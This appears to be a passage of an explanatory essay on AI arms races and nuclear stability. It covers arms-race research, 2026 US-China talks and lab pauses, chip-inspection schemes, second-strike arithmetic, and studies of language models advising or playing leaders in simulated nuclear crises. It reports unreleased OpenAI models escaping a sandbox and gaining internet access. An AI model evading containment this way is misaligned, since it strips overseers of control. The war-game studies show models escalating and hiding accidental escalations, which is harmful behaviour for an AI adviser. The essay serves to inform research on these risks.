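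Britain then outbuilt Germany, and by August 1914 it had about 20 of the new battleships to Germany's 13. The British war minister, Richard Haldane, had gone to Berlin in 1912 to discuss limits, but Germany wanted a promise of British neutrality in return. By then Germany was moving money to its army. The war grew out of a crisis in the Balkans, two years after the naval race began to cool. The race helped push Britain towards France and Russia, so it probably did more to determine which side Britain took than to start the war.

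In *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. War followed in 23 of the 28 disputes in which both sides had been arming rapidly, and in only 3 of the other 71. Critics replied that he had split the two world wars into many separate pairs of countries, so a few very large conflicts accounted for most of his wars. Paul Diehl (1983) counted wars and arms build-ups differently and found that only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, and that 10 of the 13 wars had no such build-up before them.

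In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), Susan Sample tried to settle the disagreement and found that disputes were more likely to become wars when both sides had been arming. Her later work found that this link largely disappeared among major powers after 1945, as one would expect if nuclear deterrence worked. In *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (2005), Gibler, Rider and Hutchison identified arms races among rival states whether or not a dispute followed. Earlier studies had looked only at countries already in a dispute, so they could not show whether arms races cause or prevent disputes. The 2005 study found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely.

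The main objection to the claim that arms races cause war is that hostility causes both. States arm against their enemies, and enemies are more likely to fight anyway. Comparing rivals only with other rivals removes part of this problem, but rivals may arm fastest when they already expect a war. Studies of arms races also measured military build-ups, while private companies pay for most AI development. The evidence suggests that an arms race is a warning sign of war and perhaps a modest cause of it. If two nuclear powers are competing over AI, a sudden shift in power between them is a greater worry than the arms race itself.

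### Whether China is in the race

Much of the talk of a race comes from the United States. In 2024, a congressional commission proposed a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first, and President Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if the government believes regulation helps China.

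Mazarr reports that Chinese experts emphasize using AI widely, and this emphasis also matters in the RAND model. If China can get most of the benefit by adopting what others invent, the gap between A and B is smaller for China, so it has less reason to accelerate.

Public behaviour is weak evidence about a programme that a government would want to hide. Even if China isn't pursuing superintelligence, it competes in military AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research organisation, told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Rhetoric about a race could also cause one, because Chinese leaders who hear that Washington wants to dominate the world through AI have a reason to start racing, whatever they had planned before.

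American policy has been inconsistent. Rendall and colleagues point to the government's decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, under certain conditions, as a sign that it doesn't always act as if it were racing. But on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules, including for chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China threatened countermeasures that week, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

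The US and Chinese governments also agreed in September to hold what the White House calls a Super Intelligence Dialogue, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. China called it an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides want to prevent misunderstandings, share good methods of testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control, and set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents.

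Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks contains this. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said more broadly that the two countries should ensure that AI stays under human control. The leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. A warning channel could keep one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but none of the announced aims would limit how fast either country develops AI. Trump also rejected "any form of globalist regulation" at the summit.

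### The pauses and pledges of 2026

AI companies face the same incentives as states, and their conduct in 2026 suggests how competition can limit caution. In February Anthropic rewrote the policy in which it had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts, that a developer with rivals close behind can take few precautions without losing its lead.

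Yet several companies slowed down later in the year. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused its most advanced training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI paused again in September after another model gained limited internet access. That pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI decided for itself when its defences were good enough to resume. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI told two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, that it had fixed the weaknesses they found in its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

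The companies have also asked for limits that would bind all of them. On 12 September, the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed a slower pace of development in the space of nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). On 29 September, leading laboratories signed a White House accord promising to police themselves, but the accord is voluntary.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the initial training of its next major model by at least six weeks, to January. He said no safety incident had caused it. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the lost time. Eleven days before the announcement, Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion in its first public sale of shares, so it now has many more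 investors to answer to if a rival overtakes it.

Amodei also asked Congress for mandatory risk assessments and independent audits. He suggested that companies be required to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government have legal power to block training or releases. The same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how much more intelligent than humans AI may become, with each laboratory proving its safeguards before going further. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) notes that eleven weeks after Amodei's first appeal in September, there were still no new laws.

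David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that small developers, unlike large laboratories, cannot afford to comply with such rules. The companies would benefit from weaker competition, but their warnings could still be true. A six-week delay also has an immediate downside for Anthropic.

In the RAND model's terms, the leading companies are behaving as though the shared cost has become large. If they are sincere, they are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, but they lack assurance that the others will slow down too. A law could provide that assurance inside the United States, but it would not bind Chinese laboratories. American companies and officials would still have a reason to hurry unless the two governments could check on each other.

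### What inspectors could check

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, which take years to build and are hard to hide. AI is much harder to inspect because its military and civilian uses look so alike that inspectors would have to look closely to catch cheating. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe argue that it also matters how deeply a technology is embedded in a country's armed forces and economy. If it is used throughout both, close inspection exposes military and commercial secrets unrelated to the agreement. That is a problem for AI, since the same model may be used to plan deliveries for a supermarket or an army.

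Chips are the most promising thing to monitor because training a leading model takes a great many of them. Yonadav Shavit set out one scheme in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023):

- Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) held in its memory.
- The developer keeps records of its training runs that can account for those snapshots.
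- Governments track the supply of chips so that nobody can build up a large secret stock.

Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips. If 1 percent of a country's chips had been used in a forbidden training run and carried evidence of it, inspectors who checked 300 chips would have about a 5 percent chance (0.99^300) of missing that evidence entirely. A modest sample can catch a large violation, provided that the list of chips is complete and nobody has tampered with them. Neither condition is easy to meet, because China is building up its own chip industry, as Bessent acknowledges, and each country would have to trust monitoring devices in chips that the other had made.

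Even a perfect system of this kind could not show what a government meant to do with a model or whether the model was safe, though it could show roughly how much computing power a project used and whether the developer's account of a run was true. It would also miss a stolen model running on undeclared chips. Rendall and colleagues warn that better algorithms will probably let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run, so counting chips may only help temporarily.

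AI might ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy. Two governments could give an AI inspector access to a data centre and allow it to report only whether the other side had broken the rules. Each would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the inspector, and no system has yet been shown to be that secure. Rendall and colleagues suggest that joint research on AI safety might succeed even if arms control fails, because it would improve the chance that whoever first builds superintelligence knows how to control it. Such research needs far less inspection than a limit on development, though some of what the countries shared could also help each build more capable systems.

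## Whether AI can undermine nuclear deterrence

A country that falls behind in AI may still be safe from conquest if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons. AI would remove this protection if it let an attacker destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear forces, or stop the few weapons the rival fired back. Strategists call attacks on nuclear forces "counterforce", to distinguish them from attacks on cities.

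To keep a second-strike capability, a state needs some of its weapons to survive an attack and a way to order their use. It hides submarines at sea, moves some missiles around on trucks, and puts others in reinforced concrete silos. It also builds enough weapons that an attacker is likely to miss some, and keeps several separate channels for sending launch orders. AI might weaken these protections by finding the hidden weapons, improving missile defence, helping hackers break into command systems, or coordinating a strike on everything at once.

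### The arithmetic of survival

Suppose an attack destroys each of n launchers independently with probability q. The chance that none survives is qⁿ. This is about 35 percent for 10 submarines and q = 0.9, and about 37 percent for 100 launchers and q = 0.99. In both cases, one launcher survives on average. To have a 95 percent chance of destroying every launcher, an attacker would need q to be about 0.995 against the 10 submarines and 0.9995 against the 100 launchers.

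The assumption of independence matters a great deal. If an attacker has an even chance of destroying each of ten submarines, independently of the others, its chance of destroying all ten is about 1 in 1,000. But if there is also a 10 percent chance that it has discovered a shared flaw that would let it destroy them all, such as a sound that every submarine of that class makes, the chance that none survives rises to about 10 percent. Building ten more submarines of the same class would hardly reduce it. The risk of a shared flaw is one reason the United States and Russia each keep submarines, land-based missiles and bombers.

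The attacker's equipment can also fail all at once. For example, a tracking system might find all ten submarines 90 percent of the time and, because of a software fault, none of them the other 10 percent. The average q is still 0.9, but the attacker now has a 90 percent chance of complete success and a 10 percent chance of facing the rival's whole submarine force.

Decoys can change the answer even more. If a state mixes 10 missile trucks with 10 convincing decoys, and an attacker can strike only 10 vehicles, the attacker has a 1 in 184,756 chance of picking all the real ones by luck. The benefit disappears if the attacker can strike all 20, or if its AI learns to tell the trucks from the decoys.

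### Finding mobile missiles and submarines

To destroy a missile truck, an attacker must spot it, recognise it, and know where it is when the weapon arrives. Suppose the truck travels at 60 kilometres an hour and a nuclear warhead destroys any truck within 3 kilometres. If half an hour passes between the last sighting and the explosion, the truck could be anywhere in an area about 100 times as large as one warhead covers. If six minutes pass, that area is four times as large as one warhead covers. Real trucks mostly keep to roads, which makes the search easier, but an old photograph of a truck is still nearly useless for targeting it.

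In the 1991 Gulf War, the US-led coalition struggled to find Iraq's mobile missiles. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 brief by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, lists the improvements since then: radar satellites, drones, autonomous ground sensors, and faster data processing. AI can search far more images and signals than human analysts can. *Strategic Stability in a Rapidly Changing World* (Texas National Security Review, 2026) raises the possibility that many sensors combined with AI analysis will soon reveal much more about where rivals keep their nuclear forces.

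AI cannot analyse what the sensors don't record. Satellites pass out of view, trucks can wait in tunnels, and a state that expects an attack can jam or destroy the sensors or feed the AI false information.

Submarines are harder to find because seawater quickly absorbs light and most radio waves, so hunters rely mainly on sound. AI could help them pick out a submarine's faint engine noise from the sounds of waves, whales and cargo ships. The hunters would still need sensors across huge areas of ocean, and the submarine's owner might notice and disable them. During parts of the Cold War, though, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol, according to the Belfer Center brief. The Soviet Union responded by building quieter submarines and keeping many of them near its own coast. No public evidence shows that any country can now track all of a major rival's submarines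 at once.

If the oceans did become transparent, states would have other options. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon passes on a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where a foreign navy could not follow them.

### Shooting down the survivors

A missile defence must detect a launch, track the warhead, tell it apart from decoys and guide an interceptor into it. Telling warheads from decoys is especially hard in space, where there is no air to slow a light balloon more than a heavy warhead. AI could help by comparing small differences in how the objects move or give off heat, and by choosing which object each interceptor should pursue. The United States has 44 ground-based interceptors in Alaska and California, designed to protect its territory from a small North Korean attack with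 long-range missiles. They have hit their targets in only slightly more than half of their tests.

A modern missile submarine can carry 80 or more warheads. Even if a defence had a 95 percent chance of stopping each one, four would get through on average, and the chance of stopping all 80 would be under 2 percent. The same defence would have an 81 percent chance of stopping all the warheads in a retaliation of only four. A defence that could not reliably stop a full attack could therefore look valuable to a state that planned to strike first, which helps to explain why Russia and China object to American missile defences.

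Fearon considers a perfect defence even less likely than a perfect first strike. Attackers can use hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably, or send weapons partway round the Earth in orbit. They can also avoid missiles by smuggling small bombs into a country or releasing underwater drones near its ports. In 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields, so this kind of delivery is plausible.

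Russia has already built a weapon of this type. In 2015 it revealed a nuclear-powered underwater drone, now called Poseidon, that would carry a huge warhead to the American coast. Geist and Lohn point out in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018) that the drone would need to steer itself because communicating under water is difficult. AI can therefore help a state preserve its deterrent, though Geist and Lohn worry that unfamiliar weapons like this could make the nuclear balance less stable.

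### Breaking into command systems

Hackers might not need to find a submarine if they could stop it from receiving orders. They would have to break into some of the world's best-protected networks, understand unusual equipment, remain hidden for months or years, and make their code work at the right moment. AI that is good at finding software flaws would help them break in and perhaps help with the other tasks. According to *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, technical experts broadly agree that perfect network security is impossible. But Lindsay's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* stresses how hard it is to gain remote access to nuclear command systems and control them secretly.

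The network's layout also matters. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, asks when cyber operations make nuclear war more likely. *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (Texas National Security Review, 2026), which discusses her essay, describes her use of percolation theory, the mathematics of how networks fall apart as they lose connections. A network that routes every message through a few hubs is efficient and easy to control, but an attacker who disables those hubs can cut off everyone. A more scattered network withstands such an attack better but may be harder for leaders to control.

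Fearon's main remedy is the air gap, which keeps a system physically disconnected from outside networks. He also suggests combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes. But the computer worm Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant whose control systems had no internet connection. An air gap also cannot protect against the people who work behind it, and Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail them.

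Still, cutting communications may not prevent retaliation. Every new British prime minister writes letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government, and the letters stay in a safe on board. Fearon adds that damage to communications would usually be temporary, so an attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before engineers restored contact.

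### Striking everything at once

A successful first strike would have to combine most of these methods within minutes. If the attacker hit the submarines an hour before the missile trucks, the trucks could disperse or fire. AI could plan such an operation and adjust it as new information arrived. This would be a very large scheduling problem, but computers handle that kind of problem well. But thousands of sensors, missiles, programs and people would all have to perform correctly. If an operation has 1,000 essential steps and each works 99.9 percent of the time, the chance that they all work is only 37 percent. Spare equipment would improve the odds, but backups often have the same faults as the equipment they replace.

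The attacker also cannot learn its true odds of success. Being 95 percent confident that a step fails less than once in 1,000 attempts requires about 3,000 trials without a failure. States can test a missile many times, but they cannot rehearse an attack on a rival's submarines, trucks and command posts while the rival tries to stop them. Simulations rest on guesses about what the rival would do. This is Fearon's strongest argument, and it does not depend on how intelligent the AI is. A superintelligent planner might design a better attack, but a president would still have to risk the country's cities on a forecast nobody could check.

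### The dispute over counterforce

Worries about disarming strikes are older than today's AI. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argued that technology was making it much harder for states to hide and protect their arsenals. As evidence, they reported that a warhead fired from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance in 2017. If warheads succeed or fail independently, an attacker would have needed 49 of them in 1985 to be 99 percent sure of destroying one silo, and only two in 2017. Firing three of the newer warheads at each of 200 silos would have an 82 percent chance of destroying them all.

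Better guidance produced this change, with little or no help from modern AI. The calculation also leaves out submarines and trucks, and assumes the missiles are still in their silos when the warheads land. But it shows that a form of protection that worked for decades can lose most of its value within one generation.

The year that article appeared, RAND held three workshops on how AI might affect nuclear security by 2040. The workshops had 50 places in total, filled by nuclear specialists, AI researchers and officials. Geist and Lohn report that one group, made up mostly of nuclear specialists, concluded that AI could let a state track and target a rival's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included an expert on generative adversarial networks, disagreed. In these networks, one AI learns to make fakes that another cannot detect. The group thought that most machine learning can be fooled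 in this way, so states could hide their launchers from it. A later group of policy specialists favored attacking the sensors and communications the AI would depend on.

AI has advanced much faster since 2017 than many people expected, but that does not settle the workshops' disagreement, because AI can also design better decoys. Fearon cites Edward Geist, one of the two RAND researchers, who later argued that combining the sensor data for a disarming strike may be impossible even for an ideal computer, since the defender can always make the problem harder by adding decoys. This seems too strong if it means that no arsenal could ever become vulnerable. A poor country may be unable to afford enough decoys, or may not know that its existing ones have stopped working.

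Fearon doubts that an AI lead would allow conquest because he thinks nuclear weapons changed the role of military strength. Size and skill decide conventional wars. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome may win even if it is weaker. North Korea has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make invading it extremely dangerous.

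Lieber and Press accept that powerful countries can still protect their arsenals, so the disagreement is mainly about weaker countries. Even a weak arsenal may deter an attack. In the earlier example, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one of the 10 submarines survives, and even a much smaller chance of losing several cities would deter most governments. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes this as the optimistic view of nuclear deterrence. If that view is right, AI would have to make a first strike almost perfect before an unprovoked attack became tempting.

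### When fear is enough

The optimistic view is less reassuring in a crisis. Suppose that a rival's first strike would destroy 100 of a country's cities. If the country strikes first, on average one of the rival's submarines survives and destroys 20 cities. In calm times, no sane leader would accept that loss. But if the leader thinks there is more than a 20 percent chance that the rival is about to attack, the country can expect to lose more cities by waiting than by striking first. The rival's leaders can make the same calculation, and each side's fear gives the other more reason to be afraid. Fearon considers a first strike driven by this fear more likely than a planned attack in peacetime.

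Mueller pointed out that such fears can be dangerous even when mistaken. Geist and Lohn add that a tracking system that nearly works could be more dangerous than one that already does. According to *Against racing to AGI*, nuclear powers that fear losing their weapons will move towards hair-trigger alert and have to take seriously ever more ambiguous signs of an attack. Small nuclear states have a particular reason to use their weapons early. Defense Priorities, a Washington research organisation, describes the concern that they might "go early and go massively" before losing the ability to fire.

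*Hacking Nuclear Stability*, a study based on a war game with 580 players, suggests that overconfidence in a cyber exploit is more dangerous than fear of one. Some players learned that their own nuclear command system had a cyber vulnerability, while others learned that they could exploit one in the enemy's. Players who had an exploit were inclined to attack the enemy's forces more aggressively. Players who feared for their own systems showed no immediate urge to use nuclear weapons first, but vulnerability did encourage players to hand launch authority to subordinates or machines. Real leaders might behave differently, because players in a game do not fear for their own families, but the result is a reason not to sell governments an AI tool advertised as able to disable a rival's arsenal.

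Fear can also lead states to build more weapons. If an attack has a 50% chance of destroying each launcher, a country needs 10 launchers to keep its chance of losing them all below 1 in 1,000. It needs 66 if the chance of losing each one is 90%. If AI raised that chance from 50% to 90%, or if the country's generals merely believed it had, they would have a case for more than six times as many launchers. The rival would see the new launchers and might build more weapons in response.

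Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that states with more confidence in their second-strike forces are less likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways, such as letting machines speed up escalation. He acknowledges that there is too little evidence to test this, because states have only begun to put AI into their nuclear systems. If he is right, the United States would be somewhat safer if China or Russia trusted its own nuclear forces to survive a first strike, and attempts to make those forces vulnerable could backfire.

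### Arsenals and treaties in 2026

Governments face these problems with fewer limits on nuclear weapons than they have had for decades. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed each to inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. Without inspections and exchanges of data, each side must rely more on its own intelligence, which makes worst-case guesses more likely.

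China has never accepted such limits and is expanding its arsenal quickly. *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* (Lieber and Press, 2023) put that arsenal at about 350 deliverable warheads and cited a Pentagon projection of at least 1,500 by 2035. In December 2025 the Pentagon estimated China's total stockpile in the low 600s and expected it to exceed 1,000 by 2030. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) says that China, Russia and the United States are all trying to upgrade their arsenals, partly to fill what they see as gaps in their ability to deter.

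President Trump ordered a much larger American missile defence in January 2025. The plan, now called Golden Dome, includes interceptors in orbit, and in May 2025 he put its cost at $175 billion. Independent experts have said it would cost far more. Even a system that fell well short of the plan could encourage Russia and China to build more missiles or develop new ways around it.

Little of this is due to AI so far. New START ended because of the war in Ukraine and disagreement over whether China should join a new treaty. Satellite photographs showed China building hundreds of missile silos in 2021, before the recent surge in AI. President Reagan proposed a shield against Soviet missiles in 1983, and cheaper rockets probably did more than AI to revive the idea of interceptors in space. AI's main effect so far has been to give military planners another reason to doubt that today's forces will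 be safe in twenty years, which matters because a new submarine may serve for forty years.

A new treaty that cut arsenals could make them easier to destroy completely. If an attack destroys each launcher with a probability of 0.99, cutting an arsenal from 100 launchers to 50 raises the chance of losing them all from 37 to 61 percent. Lieber and Press concluded that further cuts could be destabilising, especially when the conventional weapons, sensors and cyber tools that threaten nuclear forces face no limits. But cuts also leave an attacker with fewer warheads, so their effect depends on which weapons each side gives up. Another approach, suggested at the RAND workshops, is to monitor and limit sensor platforms rather than the AI that analyses their data. For example, an agreement to keep submarine-hunting ships and drones out of certain waters would protect a rival's deterrent without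 the need to inspect an algorithm.

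## Crisis decisions made or advised by machines

A nuclear war could also start by mistake if leaders believed a false warning. AI could make this more or less likely, depending on which jobs governments give it and how much people trust it.

### From a warning to an order

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a nearby submarine takes much less. In that time a warning has to pass through several hands. A leader who wants to fire back before the enemy's warheads land may have less than ten minutes to decide. AI could affect every step:

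| Step | How AI could help | How AI could add error or remove a check |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and radars detect a launch | Recognise launches faster and filter out harmless heat sources | Mistake something unfamiliar for a launch, or accept an enemy's fake signals |
| Duty officers judge whether the attack is real | Compare many sensors in seconds | Lead officers to skip their own checks, or replace some of them |
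| Commanders brief the leader | Summarise the situation and list the options | Leave out doubts, or supply more detail than anyone can absorb |
| The leader decides | Estimate how the rival would respond to each option | Make a guess look like a calculation |
| The armed forces carry out the order | Route the order around damaged networks | Leave less time to cancel it |

Saving time on the early steps could give the leader longer to think, but it could also leave less time if officials use the faster summaries to demand a faster answer. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that today's systems could overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis and speed up a spiral of escalation.

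The best-known false alarm happened on 26 September 1983, when a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The system had apparently misidentified sunlight on high clouds as rocket exhaust.

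Horowitz uses this case to show how AI could remove a human check. A government that trusted an AI warning system might employ fewer watch officers, and those who remained might be less willing to doubt it. The system would also have to learn mostly from simulated attacks, because there have been hardly any real ones.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because the Soviet system did not use machine learning, and a modern system trained on many examples of sunlight on clouds might never have raised the alarm. Even if Petrov had passed the warning on, senior officers and political leaders would still have had to believe it and order a launch, so nobody knows how close the world came to war.

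### Flash crashes and flash wars

Petrov's computer was reacting to clouds, but if both sides in a crisis use fast automated systems, those systems will also react to each other, as trading programs did on 6 May 2010. That afternoon, an investment firm started a program to sell about $4 billion of contracts tied to US share prices, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them on to one another. The Dow Jones share index fell to about 9 percent below the previous day's close, with most of the fall happening within minutes. The exchange's software then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Buyers returned, and prices recovered most of their losses within about 20 minutes. Experts still disagree about how much that one seller was to blame.

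Some writers use the term "flash war" for a conflict that automated systems escalate faster than people can step in. Speed is most dangerous when the systems tend to respond with more force than they faced. If each side's system answers every hostile act with 20 percent more force, the force grows about sixfold after ten responses. Leaders would have ten days to notice and stop this if each response took a day, but only ten seconds if each took a second. If the systems instead answer with 20 percent less force, the tenth response is only about a tenth as strong as the first act, however fast they run.

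A "flash war", in which automated systems escalate a conflict faster than people can react, would be harder to stop or undo than the 2010 flash crash in the stock market. In 2010 an exchange could pause trading for everyone at once, and exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. No one can pause both sides of a war, and deaths cannot be reversed. But people would usually have more time to intervene in a war, because ships and aircraft take hours or days to move, while trading programs act within thousandths of a second. A flash war is most plausible in cyberspace or between drones at close range, and it would become nuclear only if a leader ordered a nuclear strike or had already handed that decision to a machine.

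Horowitz suggests that rival governments make an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea. They would share information about these systems so that an accident would be less likely to be mistaken for an attack.

### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two countries loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, one with more nuclear weapons and the other with a much larger army.

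In every turn, each model went through the same steps:

- It assessed the crisis, its opponent and its own judgement.
- It predicted the opponent's next action.
- It announced what it intended to do (its signal) and chose what it would really do (its action). The two could differ.

Both models chose at the same time from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The side that acted more forcefully generally gained territory, and a side with a large enough lead won the game.

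Payne also built accidents into the games. Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear level, which included threats, the game had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more extreme. Only the model whose action was replaced was told about the accident. At 10 percent, ten such actions give a 65 percent chance of at least one accident, and 18 of the 21 games had at least one. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate.

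In 95 percent of the games, both sides made nuclear signals, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. Payne gives the same figure for games with tactical nuclear use, meaning limited strikes on military targets. Strategic nuclear war, the most extreme action, occurred only three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because accidents escalated the less extreme actions it had chosen.

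Some press reports said that the models launched nuclear strikes in 95 percent of games. That claim has some basis in Payne's figure for tactical use, but it is false if taken to mean all-out nuclear war. The 95 percent figure may also be too high for limited strikes, because Payne seems to have counted every action ranked at or above a limited strike, including two that are threats to destroy cities rather than strikes.

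Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, from a symbolic gesture of restraint to surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action any model took, returning its forces to their starting positions, made up 6.9 percent of choices. Never conceding is worrying in a system that might advise a government on how to end a crisis. But people who wanted to win this game would also have had reasons to avoid concessions. Several scenarios included warnings that backing down would drive away allies or invite new challenges, the scoring rewarded force, and threats to destroy cities counted for much less until someone had used a nuclear weapon.

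Deadlines seemed to change the models' behaviour. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of the eight with a deadline. Including its game against itself, it reached the level of a limited nuclear strike in 17 percent of open-ended games and in all games with a deadline. In one game with a deadline, it built a reputation for restraint over 18 turns, then chose a broad campaign of nuclear strikes as time ran out. Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only two of its six games with a deadline.

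Luck is an unlikely explanation. If GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its 12 games against other models, it would have lost all four open-ended games only about 3 percent of the time. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, including one with a warning in the instructions that the side that hesitated faced total annihilation. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios. Either way, a model that seems restrained in a calm test may not stay restrained when told that time is running out.

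### Different questions, different answers

Two 2024 studies used simulations to test language models that are now obsolete. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues put models in charge of invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

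Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight newer models single questions instead of having them play a long game. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied which real country was making the decision and asked each model every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, or it could recommend threatening or using conventional or nuclear force.

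The models recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of their answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. They recommended a nuclear threat much more often, in 8 to 22 percent of answers depending on the model. Both this test and Payne's included GPT-5.2. The difference in results is probably due largely to the set-up, since a model answering one question has no score, no final turn and no opponent that keeps attacking.

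The advice in the benchmark was also unstable. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and not in others. An adviser who wanted a nuclear threat could therefore keep asking until the model suggested one. An honest adviser could instead ask several times and tell the leader that the answers differed.

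Recommendations also depended on which country was deciding. Across all the models, 31 percent of answers for North Korea recommended a nuclear threat or strike, compared with 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and a sensible adviser might take them into account.

The language of the instructions can affect whether a model recommends a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear power facing a country with no nuclear weapons. A launch guaranteed victory with no retaliation, and the instructions mentioned neither civilians nor morality. When neither country was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 93 percent of runs in English but 17 percent in Japanese. When its country was already winning and a launch was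 unnecessary, it recommended one in 40 percent of runs in English and none in Japanese. Five other models recommended a launch in most runs in either language.

Touchent then tested whether the language of the question or of the reasoning mattered more, using the scenario in which the country was already winning. Telling Claude in English to reason in English raised its launch rate from 40 to 93 percent. Telling it in English to reason in Japanese produced a rate of 37 percent. When Claude reasoned in Japanese, it often brought up the human and moral consequences. An apparently minor instruction can therefore change the advice substantially, though reasoning in Japanese is not a dependable safeguard.

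These experiments are better evidence of how easily a model's advice changes than of how often AI would start a war. The decisions had no real consequences, and Touchent presented the choice as part of a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. Payne ran only 21 games, and developers have since replaced the models he used. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues tested people on the same tasks, so nobody knows whether people would have been more careful under the same rules.

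### How people treat a machine's advice

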